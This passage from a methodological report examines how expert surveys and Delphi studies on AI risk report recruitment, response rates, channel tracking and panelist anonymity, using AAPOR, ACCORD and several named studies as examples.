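The public form has no response rate, because nobody knows how many people saw it. The other two channels together produced 120 complete answers, 30 partial answers and 50 refusals, so 200 people are known to be eligible. Another 100 were ineligible, and 700 did not reply.

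AAPOR defines six response rates, which differ in whether they count partial answers and in how they treat people whose eligibility is unknown.

| Assumption about the 700 silent people | Complete answers only | Complete and partial answers |
|---|---|---|
| All were eligible | 120 ÷ 900 = 13.3% | 150 ÷ 900 = 16.7% |
| Two-thirds were eligible | 120 ÷ 667 = 18.0% | 150 ÷ 667 = 22.5% |
| None were eligible | 120 ÷ 200 = 60.0% | 150 ÷ 200 = 75.0% |

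The middle row assumes that silent people were eligible as often as the 300 people whose status is known. That is only one way to estimate the eligible share, and AAPOR has published a separate report on the alternatives. The bottom row assumes that none of the 700 silent people were eligible, which would be absurd here. But a reader who sees only "response rate: 75%" can't tell that the team assumed this.

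Whether to assume that nonrespondents were eligible depends on the sampling frame. Everyone on the Expert Survey's list had published at one of its venues, so those who didn't respond were eligible too. The MIT Delphi study used screening questions, so some of the people who didn't answer its emails may not have qualified.

Combining channels also hides differences between them. If everyone who didn't reply was eligible and partial answers count as responses, the combined response rate is 16.7%, but the rate is 13.5% for the author list and 31.3% for referrals.

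Undelivered invitations raise a similar problem. Sandkühler and colleagues calculated their 15% response rate for 2023 after removing 1,607 email addresses that bounced or failed. But for a list of named people, AAPOR treats an undeliverable letter as a failure to locate the person, who may still be eligible. If the failed addresses stay in the calculation, the rate is 13.8%. It drops to 13.2% if only finished surveys count, and to 12.2% if the calculation also includes the people for whom the team never found an address. These differences are small, but a team with addresses for only half its list could double its apparent response rate by leaving out the other half.

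AAPOR also expects researchers to define a complete answer before they collect any data. One of its examples counts a questionnaire as complete if the person answered more than 80% of the questions, and as partial if they answered 50% to 80%. The dispute over the London survey's response rate arose because the two sides defined a complete answer differently.

A Delphi study should record how many people responded in each round. Gattrell, Logullo and colleagues (2024), in *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)*, describe one that invited 133 people, of whom 72 agreed to take part. Its three rounds had 58, 54 and 51 respondents. The final round included 88% of those who had answered the first, 71% of those who had agreed to take part, and 38% of those invited. The 88% shows how well the study kept its panelists, but only the 38% is calculated from everyone invited, including those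 who stayed away and might have held different views.

### What guidelines for expert panels add

AAPOR's categories cover what happened to each invitation but little about why the team chose those people. The ACCORD checklist, which Gattrell and colleagues developed through their Delphi study, covers those reasons better. Its 35 items apply to any formal method of seeking agreement among experts in health research.

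ACCORD recommends that researchers report who selected the panelists, the selection criteria, and why they chose that number of people. They should also describe how and where they advertised, how many invitations they sent, and whether panelists could suggest others. The report should include incentives, response rates for each round, conflicts of interest among organisers and panelists, and the funder's role. If researchers add panelists partway through, they should explain why.

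This is most of what a reader needs, but the checklist doesn't include separate counts for each channel or the text of the invitation. The ACCORD team's own study shows why separate counts matter. In the first round, 47 of the 58 respondents lived in Europe or North America. Gattrell and colleagues explain that they sent invitations to other continents but got few responses. They report only the total, 133 invitations, so a reader can't tell how much of the imbalance came from the invitation list and how much from nonresponse. The list would be the main problem if 20 invitations went to other continents, but nonresponse would be if 60 did.

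Under CREDES, an older guideline for Delphi studies in palliative care, researchers should review and pilot everything they give the panel, from the outset of the project, to see how it affects the experts' judgments (checklist reprinted in *Youth-developed recommendations on public health planning for future pandemics*). This rule could also apply to invitations, which are usually the first thing a panelist reads and can also affect who joins the panel. A team that pilots two versions of an invitation should therefore compare the answers of the panelists each one recruits, as well as the response rates.

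Gattrell and colleagues did not intend ACCORD for fields outside health, but its companion paper, *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration*, suggests that ACCORD may be useful in related fields, such as the social sciences. The recruitment items contain nothing specific to medicine, so an AI risk study could adopt them unchanged and add AAPOR's outcome counts for each channel.

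### A detailed record from the economists study

A study can describe its recruitment in detail without naming anyone it invited. In the recruitment appendix to their 2026 economists study, Karger and colleagues state a target of 50 people for each expert group, the requirements for joining it, and the pools they drew names from.

One pool, for example, consisted of 481 people who had spoken at or attended events on the economics of AI. The appendix lists the words that an event's name had to contain, the institutions whose events the team searched, and the AI companies that had held no such events. The team invited a random half of the pool first and the rest later, after checking whether they qualified.

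For another pool, the team ranked economists by citations. Below the top ten, it skipped every third person because another project had already invited those people. A prominent economist may therefore be missing from the panel because the team never invited her.

Readers can also use the pool sizes to calculate how participation differed between groups, which the study's overall rate of 3% does not show. The team invited 454 people from companies that build leading language models and 1,755 from well-funded AI companies. The sample included only 27 industry professionals, about 1.2% of those invited. For policy researchers, the figure was 24 out of 594, or about 4%. Both percentages are approximate because some people appeared in more than one pool and the team reassigned some participants afterwards.

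The appendix also discloses mistakes, which lets readers judge whether they affected the results. Clerical errors led the team to invite too many people from some companies, in the worst case 65 instead of 50. At a participation rate of 1.2%, 15 extra invitations would add about 0.2 participants on average, so this error can hardly have mattered.

The AI system that checked whether people qualified is a more serious concern. The team made some spot checks by hand, but it says an older model and a poor setup limited the first version of the system.

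This second check could remove unqualified people who had answered, but it couldn't recover qualified people whom the first version had rejected, because they were never invited. The appendix gives no error rate for either version. The team could estimate how many qualified people the first version missed by running the better system on a random sample of the people it rejected. If the better system accepted 5% of them, the loss would be minor, but if it accepted 40%, the first version would have changed the invitation list considerably.

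Some rules are also too vague for another team to repeat. Where an economics department had more than 100 people, the team took the "first/random 100", which could mean the first 100 people listed or 100 chosen at random. The first 100 names on a staff page might be the most senior people or those whose surnames come early in the alphabet. The recruitment appendix also doesn't report how many participants came from each pool or how many people openly refused.

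### What the four main AI studies report

The four main AI studies differ most in how precisely they describe their sources and in whether they can count everyone they approached.

| Item | Expert Survey (2023) | LEAP | Persuasion tournament | MIT Delphi study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualified | Yes | Yes, for each profession | Yes, in general terms | Yes |
| Where the names came from | Exact venues and year | Exact lists and search rules | Types of organisation and outlet | Types of channel |
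| Dates of the survey | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number approached | Yes | Yes, by profession | No full count possible, because of the open call | For two of four channels |
| Number who took part | Yes | Yes, by profession | Yes, by field | Yes |
| Response rate | Yes | Can be calculated from the counts | No overall rate possible | For two channels combined |

The Expert Survey and LEAP both report what they paid and how respondents compared with the people invited. Sandkühler and colleagues also include a typical invitation letter and the dates of their reminders, and Murphy and colleagues describe how they asked for referrals. In their recruitment appendices, neither team separates people who refused from people who never replied. Saeri and colleagues put further details, including a participant flow chart, in supplementary files.

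Even a good record can leave out a number that other researchers would want. In 2023, Sandkühler and colleagues tested the effect of payment by offering $50 to 5% of the addresses they had collected and nothing to another 5%, about 1,000 people in each group. The paid group had "substantially higher response rates", so the team decided to pay everyone, but its account of the test doesn't give the two rates. Researchers with a limited budget would want to know whether $50 raised the response rate from 10% to 12% or from 5% to 15%.

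Studies also tend to describe financial interests more fully than personal ties. Saeri and colleagues report that the Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded their study and reviewed its design, but did not influence data collection or analysis. They add that some panelists may work for organisations with an interest in AI policy. These disclosures are useful, but they don't show how many panelists had worked with the organisers. An organiser could easily report this by counting how many invitees, and how many respondents, had shared an employer or written a paper with a member of the team in the past five years.

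### When nobody tracks the channels

A team that doesn't track invitations through every recruitment channel can't calculate a full response rate and will have trouble interpreting any later round of the study. The MIT team didn't track them for two of its four channels.

Suppose people who come through email invitations put the chance of a catastrophe at 12% on average, and people who come through a public form put it at 19.5%. In the first year, 60% of the panel comes through email, so the overall average is 15%. The next year, the form spreads more widely and only 40% of the panel comes through email. The average rises to 16.5%, although nobody has changed their mind. A team that recorded how each panelist was recruited could see that neither group's average had changed, but without that record it might report that experts were becoming more worried.

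Sandkühler and colleagues report that in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts, 2% among experts on nuclear and biological risks, 4.75% among general experts on existential risk, and 0.38% among superforecasters. A single median for everyone would depend heavily on how many people from each group the organisers admitted. Because the organisers reported the groups separately, readers can set aside a group they consider irrelevant. They could do the same with a recruitment channel they distrust if each response were tagged with the channel it came through.

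Tagging survey links to show which channel each respondent came through takes little effort. The Expert Survey sent each person a private link, and a team that can't do this can at least create a different link for each mailing list, blog and social media post. Forwarded links will make the record somewhat less accurate. Without tags, the team would have to contact every respondent again after the survey closed to find out which channel they used.

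### Names or anonymity?

Publishing panelists' names is the most direct way to let outsiders check a panel. Readers can then look up the panelists' work, see which institutions are missing and look for ties to the organisers.

Readers can take panelists' connections to a study into account only if they know who the panelists are. In the MIT Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues named many of their panelists as co-authors, thanked others by name and let the rest remain anonymous. One of the panelists named as co-authors, Simon Mylius, had written a harm scale that the team adapted for its severity ratings. Another, outside the core team, works at MIT FutureTech, the same research group as most of the core team. Neither connection suggests impropriety, and such connections are hard to avoid in a small field.

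Authorship can also be a reward. It may be worth more than $50 to a young researcher and nothing to a company engineer. A team that offers authorship in the invitation should report the offer along with any payment.

However, naming panelists can make them less candid or less willing to take part. An employee of an AI company who thinks its products have a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe may not want her managers to know, so she might give a lower number or decline to participate. Separating names from answers, as the MIT team did, hides what she said but not that she took part, which her employer may also dislike. At least 35 of the 272 MIT panelists are neither co-authors nor among the 54 people thanked by name, so requiring everyone to be named could have made the panel noticeably smaller.

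People who decline have a stronger claim to privacy than panelists do, because they never agreed to take part. Publishing their names would also encourage bad guesses about why they declined.

Even a list of participants can expose the people who declined. The economists study set out to invite every winner of the Nobel Prize in economics. If it had published its participants' names, anyone could have compared them with the list of laureates and seen who had not taken part. This is less of a problem when a team invites a random sample. The same study invited 1,000 of the 2,203 people in one of its pools, so a name missing from that pool could mean that the person was not invited.

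Organisers can avoid most of these problems by publishing the rules for the sampling frame and the counts for each group and channel. This lets outsiders check much of the recruitment without exposing anyone, but they still can't check individual decisions, such as whether the organisers left out a critic who met all the criteria.

If a study publishes each panelist's answers without a name but with tags for channel, profession and region, readers can recalculate the results without a particular channel or weight the groups differently. But a combination of tags may identify someone. The first round of Gattrell and colleagues' Delphi study had one respondent from Oceania. If the team had published individual answers with a tag for continent, anyone who knew who that person was could have read all of their votes. A team can reduce this risk by merging small categories, for example by combining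 Oceania with Asia, and by leaving out tags that add little. But this makes the data less useful for studying small groups, such as employees of top AI labs, whose views are often the most interesting.

For questions that public data can't answer safely, the organiser can give the full invitation list to an independent body, such as a university archive or an ethics committee. In Gattrell and colleagues' study, only the committee members who ran the Delphi could see the full list of panelists, which protected the panelists but prevented outsiders from checking the list. An independent holder could confirm the published counts, investigate a complaint that the organisers had excluded critics, and report how many invitees had ties to the team, without releasing any names. The organiser would have to arrange this before recruiting so that the invitation could explain who would keep people's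 details and for how long.
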